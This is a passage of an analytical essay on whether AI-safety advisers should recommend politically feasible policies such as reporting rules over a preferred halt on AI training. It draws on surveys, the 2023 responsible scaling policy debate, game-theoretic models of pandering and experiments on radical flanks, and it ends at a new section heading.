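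*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reduces some of these problems with an experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of regulations in December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint design, setting each proposal's features at random to work out how much each feature added to a proposal's appeal. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first, or roughly 56% against 44%. The preferences for government over company rule-making and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

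The result is good evidence that people lean towards safety, and that the lean is moderate when they have to trade safety against something else. It is weak evidence about support for a halt, since no proposal included one. Across the seven countries, people preferred international rules on average, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference, which is discouraging for a treaty between the two leading AI powers.

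Even firm public support is weak evidence that a law will pass. In 2014, 87% of Americans favoured background checks on all gun sales, but federal law did not require them. Voters may support a measure without caring enough to punish a politician who ignores it. According to CeSIA's director, AI barely appears in most polls about which issues matter most to people, though it is rising fast. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI had increased public interest in regulating it. Far fewer people may act than say they will. In one of Tiede's surveys, 37% of participants said they would give 1% of their household income to charity, but 4% did so when offered the chance.

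Those who would lose from a strict AI law care a great deal about it and have better access to officials than the public does. Political scientists have found growing evidence that American officials respond more to interest groups and wealthy people than to average citizens. These groups may also want different things on AI than average citizens do. In the seven-country experiment, respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. An adviser who discounts the polls for these reasons is making a reasonable judgement about power and shouldn't be accused of misreading the public.

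### ControlAI's briefings

The campaign group ControlAI tried an approach that others had expected to fail. It says many policy experts warned that politicians would not be receptive to talk of human extinction, binding regulation or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that some advised it to talk about current issues instead. ControlAI cold-emailed British lawmakers and briefed those who agreed to meet. By February 2026, it reported that it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation.

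The campaign's originator argued that month that most lawmakers had not heard of the danger at all, and that the Overton window had never been the obstacle. Once someone explained the danger, persuading lawmakers was the easiest part. The originator concluded that AI policy organisations should inform politicians first and worry about compromises later. CeSIA's director similarly reports meeting policymakers at international forums, at least a third of whom did not know that serious people think there is a big problem. If that is typical, some advisers have mistaken ignorance for opposition. The two call for different responses, because a lawmaker who has never heard an argument is more likely to accept it than one who has already rejected it.

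Both accounts come from people who run campaigns of this sort, and ControlAI's numbers are less decisive than they look. If all the supporters came from the briefings, about three quarters of those briefed signed up. But lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and a fair success rate would count both groups. One critic counted 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members (5%) among the signatories. The other signatories sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken publicly about the dangers of superintelligence.

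ControlAI also credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, on extinction risk and on a possible international moratorium. The critic replied that the Lords has limited power and debates several subjects every working day. A supporter of the campaign thought that winning over more than a hundred lawmakers was still a considerable achievement for such a new campaign, and that seems right. But a politician gives up very little by signing a statement, whereas a law that stopped companies from training their next models would cost some of the world's richest firms a great deal of money, and they would fight it.

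Only ControlAI's summary of the experts' warnings is public, so it is unclear exactly what they predicted and how wrong they were. They were clearly wrong if they said that no politician would sign a statement about extinction. If they said that asking for a moratorium would achieve less than asking for more funding for the UK's AI Security Institute, the campaign has not yet tested that prediction.

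### Forecasts and later events

The most pessimistic forecasts about legislation have mostly held. In 2023, Christiano doubted that a global pause was coming, and none followed that year's open letter calling for one. Much smaller measures have also moved slowly. CeSIA's director gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a dangerous virus. The US government's AI plan mentioned screening, but it was still not mandatory in mid-2026.

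Forecasts about what people would be willing to say have proved less accurate. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023. In September 2026 industry leaders called for a slowdown, and Amodei now supports government powers that he once thought unachievable. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that such talk would stay on the fringe was mistaken.

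These signs of support do not necessarily mean that adoption is closer. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* divides policymakers into four groups: those who know that serious people see a problem, those who are convinced, those who push for safety, and those who keep pushing when it requires personal sacrifice. It places the 40 members of Congress in the first two groups and finds about three policymakers in the last. Calls from company leaders need the same caution, since a leader can ask for a collective slowdown while the company keeps training, and can be sincere if he thinks that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

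The 2026 talks on AI between the United States and China are another example. They count against a forecast that the two governments would refuse to discuss AI, but they do not settle the forecasts of the European panel and CFR's respondents, which run to the end of the decade and to 2035 respectively. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depends on an agreement between the two countries by 2029. Talks matter to that plan only if they make a binding and verifiable agreement more likely.

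Hindsight makes it tempting to judge advisers by a single surprise. Suppose an adviser gives each of 20 strong proposals a 5% chance of passing, and the proposals are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so a success somewhere on the list is more likely than not, even if every one of her forecasts was exactly right. Her critics will remember the proposal that passed, and her defenders the 19 that failed. Political forecasts are also seldom precise enough to score. "A halt is unrealistic" gives no probability or date, and leaves open whether anyone will campaign for it. An adviser who wrote instead that a licensing bill had a 15% chance of becoming law by the end of 2028, if the main safety organisations asked for it, could at least find out over a number of such forecasts whether she tends to be too gloomy.

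## When recommending less than the best policy is justified

An adviser who expects a legislature to reject the policy she thinks best can defend a milder recommendation with simple arithmetic. The value of recommending a policy is the chance that the legislature will adopt it times the benefit if it does:

V = p × B

Suppose an expert thinks a halt to AI training would add 100 units of safety and has a 2% chance of adoption, while reporting rules would add 10 units and have a 40% chance. The expected benefit of recommending the halt is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, and the expected benefit of recommending the rules is 0.40 × 10 = 4 units. She should recommend the rules, even though she thinks a halt would do ten times as much good.

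This conclusion depends heavily on the 2% estimate. If the halt's chance is actually 4%, the two requests are equally good, and at 5% the halt is better. Her 40% estimate for the reporting rules has more room for error, because the actual chance would have to be below 20% for the halt to be the better request. Either error would be a factor of two, but people who follow politics can often tell a 40% chance from a 20% chance, and few can tell 2% from 4%.

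Small chances are hard to estimate partly because they are products of larger ones. To become law and stay law, a halt might have to get past a committee, the House, the Senate, the president and the courts. If the chance of success at each stage, given success at the previous ones, is 46%, the overall chance is about 2%, but at 53% it is about 4%. Being seven points too pessimistic at each stage would therefore reverse her advice. The state politicians whom Broockman and Skovron surveyed misjudged their own voters' support for background checks by 36 points.

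The formula also leaves out what would happen without her. Suppose 30 other witnesses are asking for reporting rules, and the rules would have a 39% chance without her support. Her support then raises that to 40%, which is worth 0.1. If she is one of the few witnesses willing to ask for a halt, and her testimony raises its chance from 2% to 2.5%, asking for the halt is worth 0.5. The case for trimming is strongest when an adviser's support could decide whether the mild measure passes, and weak when she would be repeating what everyone else has said.

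### Asking for both

So far she can make only one request. In practice, a committee that refuses a halt can still pass reporting rules. If q is the chance that it does so after she has asked for the halt, her request is worth

V = 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × q × 10

If the bold request leaves the rules' chance at 40%, the total is 5.9, which beats the 4 she gets by asking for the rules alone. If it makes the rules look moderate and raises their chance to 45%, the total is 6.4. If it damages her credibility so much that their chance drops to 10%, the total is 3.0, and she should have kept quiet about the halt. The break-even point is a little over 20%, so on these numbers the bold request would have to cut the rules' chance by about half before asking for the rules alone became the better choice. How audiences react to bold requests is an empirical question, and a friendly committee would probably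 react differently from a hostile one.

Two advisers can also divide the work, with one asking for the best policy and the other recommending something weaker. One reader of the essay by Leahy and Gabe mentioned the radical flank effect, in which the demands of a movement's most extreme members make its moderates more acceptable. In a footnote to *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that at least someone should be campaigning for a pause, because the attempt would show how far the public could be mobilised and which partial victories were likely. On that view, recommending less than the best policy is easier to justify when someone else is actually asking for the best one than when everyone assumes that someone else will.

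### Feasibility in political philosophy

Philosophers have asked whether a low chance of success counts against a proposal at all. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use two tests of feasibility. The binary test rules out proposals that conflict with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. The graded test ranks the remaining proposals by their probability of success, given soft constraints such as economic interests, institutions and culture. No law of nature prevents a halt to AI training, so its low chance of success lowers its rank but doesn't rule it out.

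In the calculation above, a hard constraint sets p to zero, while a soft one lowers it. An adviser who calls a halt "infeasible" and stops thinking about it has rounded 2% down to zero. Zero times any benefit is zero, so she will not reconsider even if new evidence convinces her that a halt would be worth 1,000 instead of 100. With p at 2%, that evidence would raise the value of asking for a halt from 2 to 20.

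In *Precis of Utopophobia*, David Estlund (2020) argues that a theory of justice is not defective just because there is "little or no chance" that any society will ever live up to it. He accepts that nobody is required to do the impossible. He says he is defending principles rather than practical proposals, and he grants that the likelihood of success matters when people choose practical goals.

Estlund's best-known example, from *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he cannot muster the will to wrap it and put it out for collection. Putting it out would otherwise be easy for Bill, and Estlund thinks his weak will would be a silly excuse. He sees no reason to change that verdict if the weakness is common, or even part of human nature, though he makes an exception for clinical conditions such as addictions and phobias.

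Other philosophers dispute this. David Wiens argues that justice can demand something only if some person or group has the required motivation. Estlund answers this objection in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Southwood thinks Estlund's argument against the "human nature constraint" fails, but in a way that gives Estlund other means of resisting the constraint.

This debate is useful to an AI adviser because it separates judging a policy from choosing what to ask for. If governments ought to halt AI training, their reluctance does not make that false, and she can keep saying they should even if there is only a 2% chance that they will. Estlund would let her consider that chance when choosing what to ask for, because that choice is a practical matter.

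It also matters whose reluctance she is allowing for. Suppose the committee's chair could pass a halt on his own and asks her what he should do. If she recommends reporting rules because she doubts he would agree to more, she has treated his weak will as a fact about the world, as Bill did with his own. Her answer may work as a tactic, but it doesn't tell him what he should do. She has a much better reason to recommend reporting rules if he is willing to back a halt but the rest of the legislature is not.

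None of this gives her a way to arrive at the 2%. Erman observes in *What is Political About Political Feasibility?* that philosophers have written a good deal about feasibility over two decades but have developed little theory about its specifically political side.

### Partial steps and the second best

The calculation also leaves out the fact that legislatures often adopt only part of a proposal. Half of a good policy can do far less than half as much good, and can even do harm. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once and one of them cannot, satisfying the others is in general no longer the best course and may be worse than leaving things alone.

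A common illustration is a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river. The best policy would break up the monopoly and tax the pollution. If the tax is impossible, breaking up the monopoly will still lower prices, but people will buy more and the river will get dirtier. They will be better off only if the benefit of lower prices outweighs the harm from the added pollution.

The value of a pause on AI training also depends on how much it covers. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered some computing hardware would reduce risk significantly. He was much less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone while chip production continued. Development could move to countries with laxer rules, and once the pause ended, developers would have more hardware and could catch up faster.

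Karnofsky similarly feared that a partial pause could be followed by a faster race. He also described rules with so many loopholes that they would work as an honour system. The developers most worried about safety would drop out and leave AI development to the least worried.

Adding this possibility can reverse the advice again. Suppose the halt has a 5% chance of passing in full, which is above the break-even point, but asking for it also creates a 15% chance of a botched version worth −20. The request is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, so reporting rules are again the better choice.

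The danger of a botched pause is disputed. One reader of Christiano's post argued that there was little evidence for the fear of accumulating hardware, because companies that train ever larger models attract investment in more chips, so a pause on training should slow chip production too. If that is right, leaving hardware out of the ban would matter less. A reader of Karnofsky's post doubted that the public would support banning new hardware for more than ten years, because doing so would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia. So, if Christiano is right, a pause needs a ban on new hardware to be safe, but including one makes the pause hard to pass.

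An adviser has to judge each proposal by what would remain after legislators removed the parts they disliked, because Lipsey and Lancaster's result does not show that partial steps usually do harm. Half a set of reporting rules, for example, would still produce some reports. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar claim for the much more ambitious agreement in AI 2040, the scenario in which the United States and China jointly slow AI development. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the plan is unlikely to happen but "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and transparency would achieve a lot without the rest. If he is right, campaigning for it is safer than campaigning for a pause that has to be complete to work.

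### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

Arguments about trimming recommendations became public in autumn 2023. That September, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued for such policies. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, expected good policies to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly if widely adopted, but it also expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". Anthropic had just published its own policy, which it later changed.

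In October, Leahy and Gabe accused many supporters of these policies of lying, whatever their intentions, by keeping quiet about wanting a stop. They also complained that when they argued for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue. In their view, each expert who kept quiet made it harder for others to speak. They wanted Open Philanthropy, company safety teams and the heads of AI companies to say together that progress should stop, so that nobody would face the consequences alone.

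They singled out Christiano as "the loudest silence". A reader pointed out that Christiano had published his post on the policies that same day. In it, he said that a pause would be safest in an ideal world, but that it would be politically difficult and costly, so "I don’t want it to be the only option on the table". Christiano later replied that he had never hidden his views and often told people that building AI later and more slowly would be safer.

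Karnofsky stated his preference for a pause more directly, in a heading. He called responsible scaling policies "a robustly good compromise with people who have different views from mine". He had in mind people who thought the risks far-fetched, people who thought them real but manageable and believed that safety researchers needed more advanced models to work on, and people who cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He thought they could all agree that certain dangerous capabilities would justify a pause, and that once they had agreed to prepare for one, they could revise the conditions.

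Both men therefore recommended less than they thought best and said so. Several readers thought honesty required no more than this. One compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it is more likely to pass, which is dishonest only if the campaigner misrepresents the preference for $20 elsewhere. Another wrote that social movements would have achieved nothing if they had refused to compromise or to start from people's existing views. A third worried that the essay would lead people to treat genuine disagreement as secret dishonesty. That worry seems justified, since outsiders would struggle to distinguish an expert who thinks good regulation could make AI development safe enough from one who secretly wants to stop it.

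*On lies and liars*, by one of the essay's two authors, replied to the criticism. He defined lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, and he included omissions. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is. But he wanted very high standards when the subject was human extinction, because people would agree more easily on the danger if they knew everyone's real opinions.

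The minimum-wage comparison helps justify recommending less than the policy one thinks best, but not staying silent about that preference. Voters already know that some people would like $20, whereas a politician reading a technical proposal for company policies in 2023 could easily have been unaware that some of its supporters would rather pause AI development. One contributor to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that people who keep their full beliefs to themselves make it harder for others to be honest, but she thought the words "lying" and "cowardice" were wrong. She had once made the same complaint, and became more sympathetic to those people after moving to Washington.

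Readers of Christiano's post debated how much disclosure to ask for. One wanted every company policy and regulatory proposal to include a statement that a good enough pause would be the ideal solution, if its writers believed that. Otherwise, this reader argued, people with influence over policy would never learn that the only objections were about feasibility. Another feared that this would become a purity test, and argued that climate scientists would not help their cause if they had to endorse the end of capitalism because it would solve the problem in theory. The first reader answered that describing what would work is different from endorsing it as a policy, and that both statements fit in one sentence.

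If the adviser tells the committee that she would prefer a halt but is asking for reporting rules, she may lose some support for the rules. Suppose their chance of adoption falls from 40% to 35%. Using the earlier numbers, that lowers the expected value by 0.5, which an increase of half a percentage point in the halt's chance would offset. One adviser may not achieve even that, but many advisers speaking together might. This is the best argument for the joint statement that Leahy and Gabe wanted, and it doesn't require accusing anyone of lying.

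#### Disagreement about benefits

The two sides also disagreed about how much the policies would reduce risk. Christiano estimated that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold. One reader called this "wild" and thought that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. Christiano replied that he had been imagining international coordination to regulate AI rather than voluntary action by companies. He still thought this would take much less political will than a global moratorium, but said the point was debatable.

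That reply matters for anyone using the formula, because p and B have to describe the same policy. Voluntary commitments by a few companies had a high chance of adoption and a modest benefit. Internationally enforced rules on the same model might have had a very large benefit but a much lower chance of adoption. A supporter who multiplied the tenfold reduction by the voluntary commitments' chance of adoption would have made those commitments look far better than they were.

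#### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Perhaps the most important disagreement was about whether a mild policy makes a strong one more or less likely later. Christiano thought responsible scaling policies would make regulation easier by giving governments working examples and making serious precautions seem normal. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he believed the opposite. Critics called the policies safety-washing, a way for companies to look careful while carrying on as before.

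One reader traced the disagreement to two theories of politics. Some people think political influence is a limited resource, so if there is only one chance to legislate, a weak law wastes it. He thought this was mistaken and that small improvements generally lead to larger ones, because governments cannot bind their successors, existing agencies easily take on new tasks, and new leaders prefer passing their own laws to repealing old ones.

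This matters more when the strong policy has a better chance of passing later. Suppose a halt has a chance L of passing in later years, and adopting reporting rules now would reduce that chance to zero. Asking for the rules brings a gain of 4, as before, and an expected loss of 0.40 × L × 100, or 40L. The loss is larger than the gain if L is above 10%. Someone who gives a later halt a 2% chance has an expected loss of 0.8 and can reasonably ignore the problem, while someone who gives it a 30% chance has an expected loss of 12. People who fear that mild policies will block strong ones may just be more optimistic about a halt than their opponents, and no more cynical about companies.

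Karnofsky addressed the same worry by considering two cases. If there was strong political support for going further, governments would treat company policies as a minimum. If there was not, having pauses written into industry standards at all would be a great help. He concluded that the risk was fairly low. The argument works if company policies don't affect whether that support exists, but the critics feared that the policies would reassure politicians, who would then lose interest in going further.

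### Advice for several levels of political will

An adviser can avoid some of these choices by recommending what to do at each level of political will. In October 2025, Greenblatt laid out four such plans. Plan A assumes enough will for a strong international agreement and an enforced slowdown. Plan B assumes a US government willing to gain time for American companies, and Plan C assumes a leading company willing to use its lead for safety work. Plan D assumes that perhaps ten people at each company are trying to put safety measures in place, with little support from its leaders. AI 2040 uses the same letters, with some changes, and adds a Plan S for shutting development down.

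The researcher from the opening example could give the committee the same kind of advice. She could recommend a specific halt in case the committee is willing to order one, and specific reporting rules in case it will pass only those. This advice contains no political forecast, so it would hold even if the 2% figure were wrong. It would also give the committee member no reason to conclude that she opposes a halt or thinks reporting rules are enough.

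Roger Pielke Jr. recommended something close to this in *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book about the roles scientists can play in politics. He distinguishes issue advocates, who try to narrow a decision-maker's choice to one option, from honest brokers, who set out the range of options and what is known about each, and let the decision-maker choose according to his own values. Pielke considers open advocacy legitimate, but he objects to advocates who claim to be reporting only the science. An expert who trims her recommendation for political reasons without saying so comes close to doing this, because she presents a political judgement as a technical one.

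An adviser who presents several plans still has to do some political forecasting, because most readers will remember only one of them. AI 2040 includes a year-by-year scenario and more than a dozen supplements, but Mowshowitz expected about five points to survive in public discussion, the first being that AI development should slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the prescription as "slow everything down". An adviser with four plans must choose which to put in the title and which to devote the meeting to, and she needs the same estimates of p and B as before to make those choices.

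The AI Futures Project presents the ambitious scenario in *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation rather than a prediction, though one it considers "plausible enough to aim for". Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Lawfare that the scenario simply assumes the government does what they recommend. He told Axios, "We think it’s still good to recommend what would actually be good", even if the audience probably won't listen.

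Politics nevertheless affected what they recommended. According to Mowshowitz, they were sympathetic to Plan S but did not recommend it because they thought a shutdown agreement would be unstable and hard to get support for. He also reports that they would have preferred a slower handover to AI than the one in the scenario. Stability and support both concern whether governments would adopt a policy and keep it, so by the definition used here Plan A is partly trimmed as well. The trimming is easy to see because the list includes Plan S and the reason for rejecting it.

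The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the division of galaxies out of the main text because they feared putting off policymakers in Washington. They moved it to an epilogue and a supplement, where anyone can read it. That seems a reasonable way to handle a distracting subject, and it is quite different from leaving out the policy one would prefer.

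Alexander gives two reasons for publishing a plan that governments will probably not adopt. The first, which he heard from Kokotajlo, is that the plan could set a minimum standard. When a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it would turn out as well. The second is Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. On this view, preparing a plan can raise its chance of adoption. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI crisis in the next few years, and that in a crisis a halt would have a 25% chance of passing if someone had already worked out the details and a 5% chance if not. Preparing the plan is then worth 0.20 × (0.25 − 0.05) × 100 = 4, as much as asking for reporting rules today, and one organisation can do both.

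However, the prepared plan has to be good enough. A commenter on *AI 2040* agreed that it is best to prepare for the unlikely case that political will suddenly appears, but thought Plan A would fail even then because it would not stop researchers from discovering a much more efficient way to train AI.

A list of options has its own risks. The adviser decides what goes on it, and if she leaves off a halt because she thinks it hopeless, her view of feasibility still limits the advice. Politicians may also pick the least demanding option and say that experts proposed it. Dividing advice by level of political will can suggest that the level is fixed, when the advice itself might change it. One critic of AI 2040 argued that its framework treated political will as a given and not as something to work on.

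An adviser can handle some of this in the wording of the headline. "Halt training if you can, and require reporting if you cannot" is short enough for a journalist to quote in full, and it shows the committee which option she prefers. The order matters, since "require reporting, and consider a halt" describes the same two policies, but most readers would think she wants reporting and is only open to a halt.

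## How advisers adjust to expected rejection and how audiences react to bold proposals

An adviser who expects a committee to reject a halt may never propose one. If the committee knows she does this, it will interpret her advice differently, which gives her another reason to adjust it. Economists have worked out what happens when both sides reason well, and social scientists have tested how ordinary people respond to bold proposals and to those who make them.

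### Pandering to a reluctant committee

In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser and a decision-maker who agree about which of two proposals is better. They differ only over doing nothing, which the decision-maker values more than the adviser. A researcher who thinks any AI law would be better than the present situation is in roughly this position when advising a committee that worries about burdening an industry.

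Each proposal first gets a random value. The adviser learns both values, while the committee knows only the prior probability of each value. She then recommends one proposal. She can't prove anything, and she faces no direct penalty for a misleading recommendation. Economists call this "cheap talk". Finally, the committee either adopts her recommendation or keeps the status quo. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

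Suppose reporting rules are worth between 30 and 130 units and a halt between 0 and 100, with every value in each range equally likely. The committee values the status quo at 80. These numbers are invented but satisfy the paper's conditions. If the adviser always recommended the better proposal, she would recommend the halt about a quarter of the time. The halt would then be worth 77 on average, so the committee would refuse it in favor of the status quo. An adviser who knows this will not always give honest advice. If she finds that the halt is worth 90 and the rules 85, she will recommend the rules.

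In equilibrium, the committee accepts every recommendation of the rules but accepts a recommended halt only with probability

q = v / (3s − 2)

where v is the lowest possible value of the rules and s is the value of the status quo, both in hundreds of units. Here q = 0.3 / (2.4 − 2) = 0.75. The adviser compares the rules, which she is sure to get, with a three-in-four chance of the halt, so she recommends the halt only if it is worth at least a third more than the rules. Because she is choosy, a recommended halt is now worth 80 on average, just enough for the committee to accept it some of the time.

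| | If she always named the better proposal | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| How often she recommends the halt | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Average value of a recommended halt | 77 | 80 |
| Average value of recommended rules | 89 | 85 |
| How often the committee accepts a recommended halt | Never | 75% |

In the remaining 11% of cases, she recommends the rules even though she knows the halt would be better for both sides. Che and colleagues call this pandering, and in this example it is also trimming. It gets worse as the committee values the status quo more. If the committee valued the status quo at 76, she could be honest. At 83, she would recommend a halt only if it was worth over 60% more than the rules, and slightly above 83, the committee would stop listening to her.

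The committee knows how she behaves but can't undo the damage, because she gives the same answer in two different situations and the committee can't tell which one it is in. When she recommends the rules, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the halt was better. But across all the times she recommends them, the halt is worth only 45 on average, so overruling her would usually be a mistake. An adviser who always halved her numbers would do no harm, because the committee could double them.

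Pandering is useful here because without it the committee would never accept a halt. A committee that wrongly thought the adviser always honest would refuse every halt she recommended, so she would gain by telling it how choosy she is about recommending one. A better mild option also makes the bold one more believable. If the committee knew the reporting rules were worth between 35 and 135, it would accept a recommended halt 87.5% of the time, because the adviser would have chosen the halt over a stronger alternative.

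Advice can also drift towards the bolder proposal. In another example from Che and colleagues, with AI labels added, a halt is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and reporting rules 4 or 6. The rules are better on average, at 5 against 4. But an honest adviser recommends the halt only when it is worth 7, and when she recommends the rules, they are still worth 5 on average. A committee that values the status quo at 5.2 would therefore accept an honest recommendation of the halt but reject one of the rules.

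In equilibrium, the body being advised accepts every recommendation of a halt and one in four recommendations of the rules. When the halt is worth 1 and the rules are worth 4, the adviser recommends the halt a third of the time. She recommends the more drastic policy, even though it is worse, because recommending the milder one suggests there is little worth acting on. A campaigner reasons in much the same way when she demands a ban because reporting rules would not seem worth a politician's time.

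So the direction of the drift depends on what the committee believes each policy could achieve. Real committees also disagree with advisers about which policy is better. In the model, the adviser is always right about what the committee will refuse, but real advisers may be wrong. If lawmakers would have accepted the halt, as ControlAI's briefings suggest some might, an adviser who expected them to refuse has given worse advice without any benefit.

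### Fear of looking biased

Advisers usually hope that people will ask for their advice again. Morris (2001) shows in *Political Correctness* how this hope can lead even an adviser with no vanity or hidden agenda to withhold what she knows.

In an AI version of his model, a new system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the adviser has evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. She tells the committee that the system is either "dangerous" or "safe". The more likely the committee thinks danger is, the more strictly it regulates. It isn't sure whether she shares its aims or is an ideologue who wants the strictest rules whatever the evidence. After the committee decides, everyone learns whether the system was dangerous. The committee then revises its opinion of her and asks her about another system.

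Suppose the committee starts 50% sure that the adviser is honest, and that ideologues always say "dangerous". If honest advisers always report their evidence, the committee's confidence in her honesty changes as follows.

| What she says | What turns out to be true | Confidence that she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 43% |
| Dangerous | Safe | 20% |
| Safe | Either | 100% |

The adviser loses credibility when she raises the alarm, even if she is right, because ideologues raise it more often. If she says "safe", the committee knows she isn't an ideologue, even if the system then proves dangerous, because an ideologue would never say that. She wants credibility only so that the committee will believe her next time. With these numbers, she would still report alarming evidence unless the next decision mattered about 12 times as much as this one. Morris proves that if the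 later decision matters enough, the committee learns nothing from her advice on the first one.

The committee can correct for the adviser's caution only on average. Suppose that honest advisers with alarming evidence admit it half the time and otherwise say "safe". A committee that knows this will take "safe" to mean a 42% chance of danger instead of 25%. But a third of these reassurances come from advisers with alarming evidence, and the chance of danger in those cases is 75%. In the rest it is 25%. The committee's estimate is therefore too low for some systems and too high for the others.

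Morris distinguishes this from a harmless kind of caution in which speakers choose different words and listeners understand what they mean. If every adviser said "serious concerns" when she meant extinction, and every listener knew it, the phrase would carry the same information as "extinction." He also finds that when listeners reason perfectly, caution doesn't make their decisions too lax on average, because they discount reassurance and react more strongly to alarm. But a legislator who takes understated advice at face value will make decisions that are too lax.

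What an honest adviser will hide depends on which bias her audience suspects. Before a committee wary of doom-mongers, she will be tempted to hold back a warning. Before safety campaigners who suspect her of sympathy with AI companies, she will be tempted to hold back good news. Such suspicion also has benefits, because it restrains advisers who really are biased and helps listeners identify them. Morris concludes that suspicion can help or harm overall.

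He describes two conditions under which advisers stay honest. One is that the adviser can prove what she saw. She has less to fear if she brings test results that other researchers can reproduce than if she offers only her judgement. The other is that the present decision matters enough compared with later ones. An adviser who thinks the next few years will decide whether humanity survives has little reason to save her credibility for a later hearing, while one who expects decades of AI legislation has more.

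### Radical groups and their moderate allies

Both models concern a single adviser. When several groups campaign on the same issue, one group's bold demand could help another's milder one (the radical flank effect) or discredit both.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments to test how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. Participants read about one group and then about a moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately and at random. In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about animal rights groups. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human consumption of animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused streets with blood and entrails.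 In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year, and it either marched or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

Average support for the moderate group was as follows.

| Experiment | What varied in the other group | Moderate version | Radical version |
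|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | Tactics | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | Agenda | 5.11 | 5.15 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | Tactics | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | Agenda | 71.0 | 71.5 |

Radical tactics slightly raised support for the moderate group, by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. A radical agenda had no detectable effect on the moderate group's support, but it reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group averaged 2.53 with the radical agenda and 4.46 with the moderate one, a loss about eight times as large as the moderate group's gain from radical tactics.

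An expert who calmly asks a committee for a halt has a bold agenda but uses conventional tactics. This evidence suggests that her request would neither increase support for somebody else's proposed reporting rules nor defeat them. If so, the earlier calculation favours asking for both policies. The experiments apply best when different organisations make the two requests. If one witness makes both, the public's dislike of radical agendas could lose her some of the goodwill she needs for the rules.

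Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, so the contrast was fresh. Opponents of a movement also try to persuade people that its moderates and radicals are the same, and nobody did that in the study. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so the results may not apply to legislators, who hear from the same groups for years and have to vote.

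### Scientists who take a side

A scientist may worry more about whether people will keep believing her findings than about helping or harming allies. In summer 2014, a team led by John Kotcher tested this concern in an experiment that one of the researchers described in The Conversation. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. In some versions, he only discussed new evidence. In others, he set out the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action on climate change in general, or argued for a specific measure.

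The scientist's credibility did not fall when he called for action, or even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations. It fell only when he argued for building more nuclear power stations, and the Earth science magazine Eos reported that the drop was slight. None of his posts noticeably lowered trust in scientists generally.

So audiences seem to tolerate advocacy, though perhaps less so when they dislike the policy. Beall, Myers and colleagues examined that distinction in *Controversy matters*, a later experiment on flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. They compared scientists who only gave information with scientists who backed uncontroversial or controversial solutions.

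A halt to AI training might resemble either of Dr Wilson's specific proposals, depending on the audience. An expert who proposes a halt may lose little credibility with the public, much of which supports a temporary ban when the alternative is no regulation. But the expert may lose a good deal of credibility with a committee chair who thinks a halt would hand victory to China.

Dr Wilson also had an easier task than most AI experts. Participants saw only one post promoting an interview, and they rated everything he wrote as more scientific than political. He was an older white man, which is what many Americans expect a scientist to be, and the researchers thought that women and non-white scientists might have less freedom. He also didn't predict human extinction. The experiment tested policy recommendations, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to alarming claims about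 risk.

### Soares's case for speaking plainly

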